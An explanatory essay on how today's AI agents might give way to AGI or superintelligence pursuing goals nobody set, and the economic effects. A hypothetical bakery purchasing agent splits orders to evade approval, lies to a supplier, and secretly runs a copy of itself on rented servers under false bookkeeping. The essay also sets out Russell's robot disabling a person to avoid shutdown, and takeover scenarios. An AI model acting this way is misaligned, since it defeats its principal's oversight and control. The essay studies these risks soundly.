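# From today's AI agents to AGI or superintelligence pursuing non-human goals in the economy

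## What today's agents are and what the transition would change

An AI agent is a computer system that plans and takes actions with tools, over many steps, to reach a goal. Most of today's agents are built around a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a text usefully. Businesses and individuals use agents to write software, look things up, fill in forms and place orders. In each case, a person or an organisation supplies the goal. Several companies are trying to build systems that match or surpass people at most cognitive work. Some researchers expect that such systems could come to pursue goals nobody gave them, and that this would change markets and the internet in ways today's agents do not. Others expect only faster and better agents that still carry out tasks for people.

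### How a present-day agent works

A language model on its own only produces text. *Sapien* (2026), a paper on restricting what agents may do, describes how a second program, the harness, turns it into an agent. The user types a task, such as paying a bill that arrived by email. The harness sends the model the task and a record of every step so far, and the model outputs either the name of the next tool to use or a signal that the task is complete. A tool is a function that fetches information (read an email) or changes something (transfer money). The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends the task and updated record back to the model. An agent works by repeating this loop until the model signals that the task is complete.

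The agent's memory is mostly the text that the harness gives the model. *Memorix* (2026) distinguishes several ways to supply it. The harness loads some files of standing rules in full before the loop starts. Ordinary files enter only when the agent opens them, and some systems search an outside store for fragments related to the current task. The owner's instructions and a stranger's web page therefore end up in the same stream of text. This allows an attack called prompt injection, in which a malicious page contains sentences that the model treats as orders.

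The loop runs within permissions that determine which accounts the agent can reach, how much it can spend and which steps need a person's approval. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for, who normally pays for the computing and can switch the agent off. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025, and their controls varied a good deal. ChatGPT Agent waited for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as a checkout. Comet, the agent in Perplexity's web browser, did not pause once it had its instruction. Twenty of the 30 had a documented way to pause or stop them, and four ran autonomously without one. The index relied on public documents and did not test the products, so an agent with no documented stop control may still have one.

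There is no standard definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions used by two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them as systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Only OpenAI's definition requires an agent to act on someone's behalf, so a system pursuing its own goals would count as an agent under Anthropic's definition but arguably not under OpenAI's. This suggests that people defining agents gave little thought to such systems.

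### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly a system that matches people across most cognitive work, but this definition is loose. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems" that do better than people at most "economically valuable work". Because this definition only counts paid work, a system could qualify while being very bad at things nobody pays for. It also requires autonomy, which would exclude a brilliant system that waited for a person's approval at every step.

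Keep the Future Human, an essay that campaigns against the race to build AGI, interprets the Charter's wording as a plan to replace workers one for one. But the wording concerns only performance, and whether employers replace workers also depends on price, law and what customers will tolerate.

Researchers at Google DeepMind define AGI by graded levels rather than a single threshold. As *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarises it, their scheme rates a system's performance and its generality separately. A general system is "Competent" if it performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, "Expert" at the 90th, "Virtuoso" at the 99th and "Superhuman" if it exceeds everyone. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is rated Virtuoso, but only as a narrow system. The scheme grades autonomy on a third scale, and no level of AGI requires any particular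 amount of it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival definitions on how well they could settle an argument, credits DeepMind's for being explicit about this. It also notes that the scheme doesn't specify how to convert human percentiles into a level and has no set procedure for revisions.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes AGI more loosely, as human-level capability or better across the vast majority of cognitive tasks. Such different definitions help explain why people dispute whether AGI has already arrived.

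For some years, Microsoft was due to lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so a good deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, followed the clause through its versions. The Information, a news outlet, reported in December 2024 that the two companies had agreed that OpenAI would reach AGI when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. In October 2025 they added a panel of independent experts to check any declaration of AGI. New terms in April 2026 made OpenAI's payments independent of its technical progress, which Willison takes to be the end of the clause. The profit test is easy to apply, but it measures commercial success, so a very lucrative narrow system could pass it.

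Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a system that far exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. DeepMind's "Superhuman" level comes closest among these schemes, though a system only slightly better than the best humans would satisfy it. In US government documents, "super intelligence" may now refer to ordinary software. An executive order of 29 September 2026 tells federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", and *What's In A Name?* (2026), a note by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that for now the new term has the same legal meaning as the old one.

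None of these definitions covers where a system's goals come from. A system could qualify as AGI or ASI under any of them and still do only what people tell it to do.

### Capability, independence and the source of goals

Capability is how well a system performs and over how wide a range of tasks. Independence is how much the system does without a person. Staufer and colleagues grade independence on five levels by the user's role, which is operator at level 1, then collaborator, consultant, approver, and finally observer at level 5. The source of goals is who or what set the system's goals. The table shows some combinations, of which the last two are hypothetical.

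| System | Capability | Independence | Source of its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Minimal | High; runs for years unattended | The householder |
| AlphaGo | Extreme, in one game | Low; plays when someone starts a game | Its developers |
| ChatGPT in ordinary chat | Broad | Level 1 | The user |
| HubSpot's Breeze agents on automatic triggers | Confined mostly to a company's own data and tools | Level 5 | The business customer |
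| A toy maze program that learned to head for green doors instead of exits | Minimal | Low | An accident of training |
| A superintelligent adviser that only answers questions | Far above human | Low | Whoever asks |

The maze program has a non-human goal in the strict sense, an objective that no human set or endorsed, but it is no danger to anyone. HubSpot's agents, by contrast, work without a human in the loop and pursue only the customer's task. Staufer and colleagues draw the same distinction in a footnote, where they define autonomy as automation without a human in the loop, not as "independent volition".

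Other schemes don't clearly separate pursuing given objectives from forming new ones. Lassiter and Bent list autonomy and goal-directed behaviour as separate dimensions of agency, which helps, but their goal-directedness covers both forming objectives and achieving them. A system that carries out orders very well could therefore be rated the same as one that sets its own objectives.

There are reasons to expect the three to rise together, since owners give capable systems more freedom, and a system that runs unsupervised for longer has more occasions when a wrong goal could matter. But these are claims about what tends to happen, and they need evidence.

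### Where a goal that nobody gave could come from

A system pursues a goal if its behaviour keeps steering towards some result even when circumstances change and obstacles appear. This definition does not require consciousness or desire. An unwanted goal can still be a human one. If a fraudster hijacks an agent by prompt injection, for example, the agent pursues the fraudster's goal.

The most familiar route to a non-human goal is a badly specified objective. Suppose a firm tells its purchasing agent to minimise the average price per item, and the agent fills the warehouse with paper clips. This is a borderline case, because a person wrote the instruction but nobody wanted that result. It is also the mildest case, since the firm can rewrite the instruction. A bad specification is harder to fix when it is in the scoring that developers used during training, because it has already shaped the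 model.

Training can produce the wrong goal even if the scoring is right. Developers train a language model by adjusting billions of numbers to make behaviour that scored well more likely, rather than by writing a goal into it, and the score depends only on behaviour. Suppose that in every training exercise, "buy what the owner needs" and "get the owner to click approve" led to the same purchases. The system would score the same whichever goal it had learned, and the difference would appear only later, in a situation where the two goals led to different purchases. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. Rewording the instruction may not fix it, because the problem comes from what the system learned in training.

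Instrumental goals are those a system pursues only because they help with something else. Money, computing power and continued operation help with nearly everything. An agent that holds back part of its budget in case prices rise is doing its job, but if training rewarded that habit in task after task, the habit might persist where it serves no task at all. Accumulation that continues after the job is finished, or at the job's expense, would be a sign of this. Without that sign, the goal still belongs to the principal, even if the agent does something dangerous such as resisting being switched off so that it can finish an errand.

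Finally, even without an accident in training, a person could start an agent with an open-ended aim, give it some funds and leave it to run on its own. To enter the index by Staufer and colleagues, an agent must already be able to pursue high-level objectives, and their example is "make money". At release, this is an assigned goal like any other. It gradually becomes a non-human one as the agent fills in the vague aim with particular ends that the person never considered, or once the person has lost interest and no human backs it any more. Such an agent would last longest if it were self-sovereign, meaning that it paid for its own computing.

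### One purchasing agent, three cases

A bakery with twelve shops might give an agent a payment card, a list of approved suppliers and the instruction to keep flour, butter and packaging in stock at the lowest cost. Any order above £2,000 would need the owner's approval.

**(a) The agent follows its instructions.** It compares prices, orders flour and asks the owner before making big purchases. If she dislikes the results, she can change the instructions, lower the card's limit or stop the agent. The suppliers deliver and get paid. They may not know that software placed the order. Staufer and colleagues found no documentation that 21 of their 30 agents disclose by default that they are AI, and six identified themselves to websites much as an ordinary Chrome browser would. If the agent orders 200 sacks when the bakery needs 20, a court would very likely treat the bakery as the buyer and leave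 it to deal with the excess.

**(b) The agent breaks rules to fulfil its instructions.** Butter prices are rising, so the agent splits a £6,000 purchase into four orders of £1,500, each small enough not to need approval. It also tells a new supplier that the bakery has thirty shops, to get a volume discount. This is a rogue agent because it acts outside what its principal authorised, although it still spends all the money on butter for the bakery. The owner can stop the order-splitting with a daily spending cap per supplier, enforced by the harness rather than just written in the instructions. The supplier can cancel, complain to the bakery or bar the agent. Amazon has already threatened legal action over something less serious, Comet's failure to identify itself as an agent.

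The parties in court would be solvent, and they would argue over how to share the loss. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) places the duty to accept or reject what the model and the tools return on the "wrapper", the software that coordinates them. But software cannot pay damages, so a judge would still have to decide whether the bakery, the maker of the harness or the supplier of the model is liable for it. Staufer and colleagues note that with agent-building platforms, neither the platform nor the business customer fully controls or sees the other's part.

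**(c) The agent spends money on a goal that nobody gave it.** The agent keeps the shelves full, but each month it also spends £400 on rented servers, which it books as stock-control software. It uses them to run a copy of itself that does nothing for the bakery. The owner can cancel the card and stop the agent she knows about. Rewriting the instruction won't help, because it isn't causing the spending, and the copy may be running outside her harness. The server company is paid on time and has no reason to look closer until somebody complains, at which point it can close the account.

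A court could probably hold the bakery liable for bills the agent ran up in the bakery's name, and could order the server company to shut the copy down. Fines and damages deter owners and developers, but they deter the system itself only if the prospect of losing money changes its behaviour. If the copy began earning its own income and the bakery had cut ties with it, there might be nobody to sue.

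The same server bill could also appear in case (b), if the agent rented the machines to compare butter prices faster. The invoice would look identical, and so might the false entry in the books. To tell the cases apart, someone would have to find out whether the agent stops renting machines when they no longer help with butter, and few owners keep records that would show this.

### The claim under examination

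The claim can now be put in one sentence: *a broadly capable AI system that pursues a goal no human set or endorsed is a different kind of economic participant from an equally capable agent with an assigned goal, and such systems would change markets and the internet in ways that agents with assigned goals would not.*

The words "equally capable" matter because even agents with assigned goals could change a great deal. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) expect agents that trade on behalf of their users to form a new economic layer, undesigned and open to the human economy around it. In one of their examples, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for their users, and one pays the other to give way. They worry that people with weaker assistants will get worse deals, and that a sudden market collapse like the 2010 "flash crash", usually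 attributed to automated trading, could happen again and spread to the human economy. All of this could happen even if every agent were loyal to its user, so such a crash would not be evidence for the claim.

It remains to ask whether case (c) differs in kind from today's agents or is just a new form of the dishonest employee, which firms and courts have always had to deal with, and when and how such systems would change what happens in markets and on networks. Answering the first question may not settle the second, because a few systems with their own goals and very little money might differ in kind from anything now running and still have no noticeable effect on markets.

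## The argument that goals of its own would make an AI system different in kind

Writers on AI safety have made most of the case for treating a system like the one in case (c) as something new. They wrote about catastrophe and said little about markets, but their reasoning applies to markets too. They argue that a system can be highly capable whatever its goal, that money, computing power and continued operation are useful for most lasting goals, and that developers could produce such a system by accident while trying to build something useful. If this is right, a capable system with almost any lasting goal has reason to gather resources and keep running, even when the people around it want it to stop.

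### Intelligence does not settle the goal

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argues in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that how intelligent a system is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal might be, meaning the goal it pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to achieve goals. On this view, a system could devote all of that skill to calculating the digits of pi or counting the grains of sand on an island.

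One might object that a very intelligent system would notice that counting sand is pointless. *The domain of orthogonality* argues similarly that if some moral truths motivate anyone who understands them, then many combinations of high intelligence and bad goals are impossible. Bostrom answers that a system could plan superbly and still lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp those truths. That answer seems sufficient for economic purposes, because forecasting butter prices and reading contracts don't obviously require moral insight, and some people with very little of it do both well.

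The orthogonality thesis only concerns what is possible. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version, in which people who can build human-level AI can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, including good ones. So nobody can rely on an intelligent AI being benevolent, but developers might still manage to give it good goals.

### Why most lasting goals favour money and continued operation

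The computer scientist Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he imagined a robot whose only goal is to play chess. The robot can't play once it is switched off, so any plan that ends in shutdown scores badly against its goal. Faster hardware would improve its play, and *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that it could use money for chess books and tutors. Copies on other machines would keep playing if the original broke. The robot would also have reason to protect the goal itself, because a future version with a different goal would play less chess. Nobody needs to program in these drives, because they follow from planning as long as the robot can foresee the results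 of its actions.

Bostrom calls the general idea instrumental convergence. Some things raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return without an urge to do so, because the trouble from not filing would get in the way of other things they want.

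*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) gives the idea of convergent instrumental goals a mathematical form. Tarsney represents ignorance of an agent's final goal by drawing its utility function, which assigns a number to each possible outcome, at random and without favouring any outcome. Something is a convergent instrumental goal if an agent with such a utility function is more likely than not to pursue it. Suppose one action leads to outcome A for certain, while another lets the agent choose later among *n* other outcomes. Each of the *n* + 1 outcomes is equally likely to be the agent's favourite, so the probability that it prefers the action that keeps its options open is *n*/(*n* + 1). This is 2/3 when there are two outcomes to choose from later and 99% when there are ninety-nine.

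The same calculation also shows the idea's limits. If one action leads to a choice between A and B, and another to a choice between C and D, someone who doesn't know the agent's goal has no reason to expect one action over the other. Tarsney proves that no convergent goal ranks all the options an agent might face, and concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. Developers also don't pick goals at random. They train systems towards outcomes that people approve of, and the calculation doesn't show how much that changes the odds.

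### How such a system could arise by accident

In *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), the computer scientist Bengio described how people might build a rogue AI. Brains are biological machines, so machines can in principle have human-level intelligence. A computer that learned as well as a person would then surpass people, because it could copy itself, pool what the copies learned and read far faster. Developers already know how to train systems towards goals. On these assumptions, people could build a superintelligent system that pursues goals on its own, and it could do catastrophic harm if those goals did not guarantee human well-being. Bengio agreed with critics that such a system would not necessarily cause harm. But he replied that nobody had yet worked out how to align such systems well enough, and that a slight misalignment matters more when the system is much more powerful than the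 people around it.

Bengio defines an autonomous system as one that sets its own goals, "possibly as subgoals of human-provided goals". This definition is too broad for the present question because it includes an agent that rents servers to compare butter prices, which has set its own subgoal but is still buying butter for the bakery. Two of the routes he describes could lead to goals that do not serve a human-provided one. In wireheading, a system trained to obtain a reward signal finds a way to control the signal directly, and keeping the signal coming may then outweigh everything its developers meant to reward. The other route is selection, in which thousands of people modify AI systems, compete with one another and copy whatever performs best. Bengio expects this to favour more autonomous systems, and a variant that happened to keep itself running would tend to stay in circulation whether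 or not anyone valued that trait.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that accidents of training scale up to anything dramatic. A system that valued green tea slightly too much would be misaligned but harmless. Known examples of such accidents often involve very simple programs, such as one that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. Language models understand instructions much better than those programs do. Thorstad told GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to imagine that its sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it rejected his suggestion of giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model understood the purpose of the instruction. But if the orthogonality thesis is right, a system can understand what people meant without pursuing it, and an answer in a chat is weak evidence of what an agent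 would do over a long task.

### What would stop working

If the premises hold and the stray copy of the bakery's agent earns enough to pay its own server bill, several assumptions that businesses and economists now take for granted would be in doubt.

Today's agent accepts new instructions because its goal is, in effect, to do whatever its owner currently asks. The chess robot's goal doesn't include following new instructions, so the robot would resist being given a different goal, even though a human gave it the chess goal. A rigid assigned goal could therefore be as hard to correct as a non-human one. But nobody wrote the non-human goal, so it has no author who might later want to change it.

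Lawsuits and fines against an agent's principal are effective whatever the agent's goal is, as long as the money belongs to somebody who would mind losing it. They fail when a copy of the agent has its own income and no owner, and that depends on the copy's independence rather than its goal.

Instrumental convergence gives some reason to think that penalties could deter the system itself. Whatever its ultimate goal, a system that has a use for money and continued operation stands to lose something from a fine or a shutdown. But the authorities have to find the money or the machines. *Rational agents have universal drives* predicts that systems will spread their copies widely so that losing any one of them matters less. Bostrom points out that for software, the survival of the goal may matter more than the survival of a particular copy, so closing one server account might be only a minor setback.

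Economists usually assume that demand ends in something a person wants. A bakery, for example, buys flour because customers eat bread. When the copy spends £400 a month on servers, the server company's staff and owners still get paid and spend the money, but the machines and electricity go to something nobody asked for. This would be true even if the copy were honest, paid its bills on time and were no cleverer than a competent clerk. The source of the goal alone makes the difference here, although £400 a month is too little to show up in economic statistics.

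### Whether the goal must be coherent and long-lasting

Omohundro argued that advanced systems will end up with consistent goals. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could waste all its resources going round in circles, and a rival could profit by selling it each leg of the trip. Such preferences are a disadvantage in competition, so Omohundro expects a self-improving system to remove them in advance, until it behaves as if it were maximising a single utility function.

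Bostrom concedes that an agent with inconsistent beliefs loses little by keeping them, and saves some effort, if it doesn't expect to meet anyone able to exploit them. The same seems to apply here. Tarsney assumes utility maximisation for his proofs but says he is sceptical of the argument that competition or training must produce it. The overall argument needs much less consistency than utility maximisation requires, since even a shopkeeper with muddled preferences has reason to avoid bankruptcy.

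The duration of a goal matters more, because Bostrom's case for self-preservation starts from a goal that extends into the future. In a 2019 public exchange reproduced in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued that once a robot has delivered the coffee, it no longer has a reason to stay switched on. Bostrom argues that even a goal that seems to have an end could keep a system running. A system with the goal of making 32 paper clips could go on checking forever that there really are 32. But he adds that it would do this only if it had no relevant reason to avoid checking again, so a small penalty per check would be enough to stop it. The harder cases are jobs that never finish, such as keeping twelve shops in stock, and businesses have many of these.

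A lasting goal also has to outweigh whatever else affects the system's decisions. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he still wouldn't rob a bank because he also values fairness and the welfare of others. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues similarly that survival may help with one of an agent's goals without helping with the whole set. According to *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014), Bostrom's 2014 book answers critics of the orthogonality thesis by supposing final goals that are stable and overwhelming, but claims only that a system could have such goals, which doesn't make the outcome likely. Laboratories have begun to test whether current models have stable goals at all.

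### When taking resources beats trading for them

An AI system can have a reason to gain resources without having a reason to steal them. In the 2019 debate, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a simple model of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch the robot off, and the robot can press a button to disable that person. In this model, the robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of an interruption. The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that people would retaliate.

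They were making different assumptions about whether other people would stop the robot. Let *p* be the chance that the person switches the robot off if it doesn't press the button, and *q* the chance that other people stop it if it does. The robot fetches the coffee with probability 1 − *p* if it doesn't press and 1 − *q* if it does, so pressing is better only when *q* is smaller than *p*. Russell's model sets *q* at zero, which makes pressing better whenever *p* is above zero. If *p* is 1% and *q* is 60%, the robot has a 99% chance of fetching the coffee if it leaves the person alone and a 40% chance if it presses the button.

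Capability lowers *q*. A system much better than everyone else at hiding, persuading or breaking into computers faces little risk of retaliation, but one of roughly human ability, surrounded by auditors, police and other AI systems, faces a good deal. The best way for such a system to get servers is usually to rent them. Bostrom accepts something like this, saying that agents without easy ways of acquiring resources may find expansion not worthwhile, and that the same may hold for agents competing with others of similar power.

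An AI system doesn't need superhuman ability to recognise that servers are useful. In an interview for Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that any sufficiently intelligent agent able to form subgoals will realise it must survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, told the magazine that people don't behave like this: someone who goes to get you a cup of coffee doesn't start accumulating all the resources in the world. That is true, but they probably do form smaller subgoals, such as checking that they have money with them.

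Thorstad objects that writers on AI risk infer too quickly from power being useful to an agent that the agent will pursue it, and then that it will do so until humanity is permanently disempowered. He finds the published arguments for the catastrophic claim unconvincing. Markets could change even if agents pursued far less power than that. For example, an agent that saves its earnings and rents more computing every month is pursuing resources, even if it never breaks a law.

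Such an agent would trade only as long as trade was its best option. Bostrom's pi-calculating system cooperates with people while cooperation yields more digits, and turns on them when it doesn't. Many firms obey regulations for a similar reason, so regulators make violations expensive. Deterring a system whose abilities were growing quickly would be harder, since the penalties that worked last year might not work this year.

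### LeCun's objection about survival instincts

LeCun's best-known objection is that people project their own motives on to machines. He and Zador wrote in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American, that intelligence no more generates a drive for domination than horns do. They argue that animals have survival instincts because natural selection favoured them, whereas AI systems didn't evolve, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people set. This is close to Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis. The objection doesn't refute instrumental convergence, because Russell's robot disables the person without having any instinct. It may also become less true if Bengio is right that competition among developers acts as a kind of selection.

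LeCun's other replies in the debate are better. He said designers would have to be very foolish to leave out safeguards, like carmakers leaving out brakes. They can also modify a machine's objective directly, which nobody can do to a person, and they can build other machines to stop one that goes wrong. Russell answered by citing Facebook, where LeCun worked. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier, and to Russell this proved that a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system connected to billions of people.

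The example also supports LeCun's view, because Facebook did change the objective. It could because it controlled the servers and because the ranking software did nothing to prevent the change. The rest of LeCun's objection is a forecast that developers will keep that kind of control over much more capable systems. Bengio suggested that part of the disagreement was about how much risk to accept, since a 99.9% chance of solving the problem would satisfy LeCun and Zador but not Russell.

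### The objection that agents are only instruments

An essay in Social Europe (2026) defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals. Its criterion is whether a system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The essay argues that present agents do not meet this criterion and are only sophisticated instruments, including the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face while working on an assigned test. A few of those agents refused to take part, but the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which the essay attributes to statistical variation.

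The definition helps settle responsibility, one of the essay's main concerns. If agents cannot originate goals, the people who make and operate them have to answer for what the agents do. But that doesn't mean every goal an agent pursues comes from a person. The maze program that learned to head for green doors didn't originate that goal, but nobody gave it the goal either. Humans would also do poorly on a strict reading of the test, since so much of what they want comes from evolution and upbringing. A system that never originates a goal could still buy things for ends that no person shares.

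The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo told Quanta Magazine that an AI would care about its survival only if it had to maintain itself under precarious conditions, as a living cell does. Survival would then be its core goal rather than a subgoal of a task such as fetching coffee. Current models don't meet this condition, because nothing they output affects whether they stay intact. An agent that had to earn its own server fees would come slightly closer, since bad decisions would lead to its shutdown.

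Boudry's *What Does AI Want?* similarly argues that models have no "locus of interest", meaning a process of replication in which some cohesive agent's survival is at stake. Bengio's selection route might one day supply such a process. Di Paolo and Boudry may both be right that present systems don't care about anything, but a buyer that doesn't care whether it survives can still pay its bills, and its suppliers would have no way to tell that it doesn't care.

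### The comparison with corporations

Corporations already pursue aims that few of the people in them hold personally. Bengio uses them to illustrate misalignment, since society wants useful goods and services but tells companies to maximise profit within the law, and gets pollution and lobbying as well. The writer Ted Chiang, whose argument Mitchell recounted to Quanta Magazine, thinks the single-minded AI in these scenarios really describes the big corporation. LeCun finds the comparison reassuring because governments have long used law to correct the aims of such superhuman entities. On this view, an AI system with its own goal would be another powerful artificial entity, different from corporations only in degree.

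Corporations, however, act through people. Employees can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist, and a court can send a director to prison. Profits also go to shareholders, who spend them on things people want, so with ordinary corporations, demand still reflects human wants. Bengio asks readers to imagine corporations that are smarter than the largest existing ones and can act without any humans.

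A firm could approach that condition gradually, automating one department after another, with no clear point at which its nature changed. But eventually the last employee who could object would leave. If the profits had also stopped going to any person, courts and governments would have lost most of what lets them manage corporations now.

### Several separate thresholds

Most of the properties behind the argument come in degrees. *Agency from a causal perspective* treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on how many actions are open to a system, how much its behaviour affects and how far it acts for reasons. That counts against drawing a single sharp line between today's agents and systems with their own goals. Yet some of the controls fail abruptly, because a system either accepts a new instruction or doesn't, and a lawsuit needs somebody to sue.

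The version of the argument that withstands objections has several thresholds, which a system could cross in any order. A trader might die without heirs, leaving a program with its own account and an instruction to make a profit. The trader assigned the program's goal, but nobody is left to correct it, and a fine would cost no living person anything. By contrast, a closely supervised agent in a careful firm might spend 1% of its budget on something nobody wants. That agent has a non-human goal, but the firm can still shut it down and has good reason to. The dead trader's program would probably cause more trouble.

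The claim is strongest for a system that has a non-human goal, its own income and the skill to avoid shutdown. If instrumental convergence is even roughly right, a system that has a lasting goal and defers to nobody has reason to seek both the income and the skill, so the three properties may soon occur together. But the same reasoning would apply to a system with a rigid goal that a person assigned and can no longer change.

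## Three accounts of how the transition could happen

Instrumental convergence explains why a capable system with a lasting goal has reasons to gather resources, but not how such systems would come to matter in an economy that people still run. Researchers have proposed three main accounts of how this could happen. In the first, a single AI system becomes far more capable than anything around it, usually because AI has taken over AI research. In the second, many limited agents reach general capability by working together, a scenario some researchers call patchwork AGI. In the third, people gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they lose control of the outcome, even if every system does what its owner asked.

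| | Single system | Patchwork AGI | Gradual delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes first | AI research inside one developer | How agents find, hire and pay one another | Who makes everyday decisions in firms and governments |
| Speed | Possibly months | Gradual, or sudden if a much better coordinating program appears | Years, though one version takes only about a year |
| What outsiders would see | Little until late | More and more dealings between agents, with no clear moment of arrival | Growing wealth, and fewer people in charge of anything |
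| Chance to intervene | Before or during the speed-up, for a few people | While the network is still sparse, through the rules of its markets | At any time, but at a rising cost and with no obvious moment to act |
| Needs a non-human goal? | Usually, in stories where people lose control | No, though the network might develop one | No |

### A single system pulls ahead

The statistician I. J. Good set out the basic idea in 1965. A machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, which could then design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

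Whether an explosion would happen depends on how quickly research gets harder. If AI systems doubled their research ability in a year, and each further doubling took half as long as the one before, the doublings would take 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which never adds up to more than two. Ability would therefore rise faster and faster until it hit some physical limit within two years. If each doubling instead took 10% longer than the last, because the easy improvements ran out first, progress would slow down even though machines did all the research. Shortages of chips and electricity, and the time experiments take, would slow it further.

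Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as summarised in Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describes how AI research done by AI could open a large gap between the first developer and the second. A system far ahead at hacking, strategic planning or economic production could then gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to shape the world's future whatever others do. Bostrom calls such a lead in any of these areas a "superpower". A system has one only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one system can hold a given superpower at a time.

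*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, tells a story of this kind about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company's AI systems take over its programming and then its research, and one of the later systems has goals that its developers didn't intend. A committee of very few people sees evidence of the problem and has a chance to intervene when it decides whether to keep using the system. *AI 2027* has a different ending for each choice.

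Markets might give little warning either. The bakery's agent could go on ordering flour while the important changes happened in one company's data centres. In *What failure looks like*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2019) expects a slower route but accepts that very fast progress would leave businesses less time to adopt AI widely. The same problems would then arise inside an AI laboratory rather than across the world.

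### Whether general capability can stay in bounded services

Drexler doubts that a single agent would play any special role in speeding up AI research. In his view, self-improvement must amount to automated research and development, which consists of many separate tasks. Better tools for each task would speed up the next round of research without any one system rewriting itself. He sees little to gain from combining every ability in one agent. Such an agent would also be harder to make safe, because its goals would have to lead to all the useful actions and no others.

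His alternative, Comprehensive AI Services, is a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded job. A translation system, for example, could translate better than any human and do nothing else. Developers combine such components into broader products. A self-driving car with a conversational interface combines vision, planning and speech. The services include developing new services, so the collection could eventually cover everything an AGI could do. Agents exist in this model too, but as products for particular jobs.

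Drexler also distinguishes being highly capable from being far ahead of rivals. If several developers have similar systems, none of them has a superpower in Bostrom's sense, however capable the systems are. People could use advanced services to design and test defences in advance, so that a later hostile system would face well-equipped opponents. This helps only if people build the defences first, and developers racing one another may not wait.

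Drexler also considers a bad case, in which developers are about to build an opaque, self-improving system that they can't trust. They could restart from copies of earlier versions and make many systems compete to produce the most compact program able to learn a wide range of tasks. Competition for compactness would strip out facts about people and the world, which a dangerous plan would need. A program can play excellent Go without knowing that it is playing a game. This approach now looks harder, because language models seem to get much of their general ability from text about people and the world.

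The usual reply to Drexler is that customers will pay for autonomy. A bakery owner who uses several bounded services still has to choose between them and check their results. An agent she could tell to run the bakery at a profit would save her that work, and an investor might want one that just makes money. Drexler partly agrees. He thinks people will probably build AGI unless something prevents it, sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and regards open-ended money-making agents as a particularly difficult problem.

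However, the reply only establishes a demand for agents that work unsupervised. Customers who want such agents don't want them to have goals of their own, so non-human goals would still have to arise by accident.

### Limited agents that are general together

Services could also join up without anyone planning the overall system. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is general. In their example, several agents produce a financial report. One takes the order and divides up the work. Another searches for market news and company filings, a third extracts revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The first agent then assembles the results into a report that no single agent could have produced alone.

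A team of agents that writes financial reports is still narrow. But if agents could find and hire one another freely, each task could go to the agent that did it best, and the network might come to handle nearly everything people can do. The agents' skills would differ partly because their tools and harnesses do, and a harness that makes a model better at one kind of work often makes it worse at others. Shared standards make combining agents easier. Examples are the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to data and tools, and Agent2Agent, which lets agents communicate.

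Cost gives buyers a reason to prefer specialists. The most capable general models are too expensive for most tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Suppose a general agent reads invoices perfectly for £1 each, while a specialist charges 2p and gets one in a hundred wrong. If each mistake costs the bakery £20, the specialist costs 22p per invoice on average. If each mistake costs £100, the average is £1.02, and the general agent is slightly cheaper. Specialists should therefore do well in routine work where mistakes are cheap, provided that splitting up the work and checking the pieces costs less than the specialists save.

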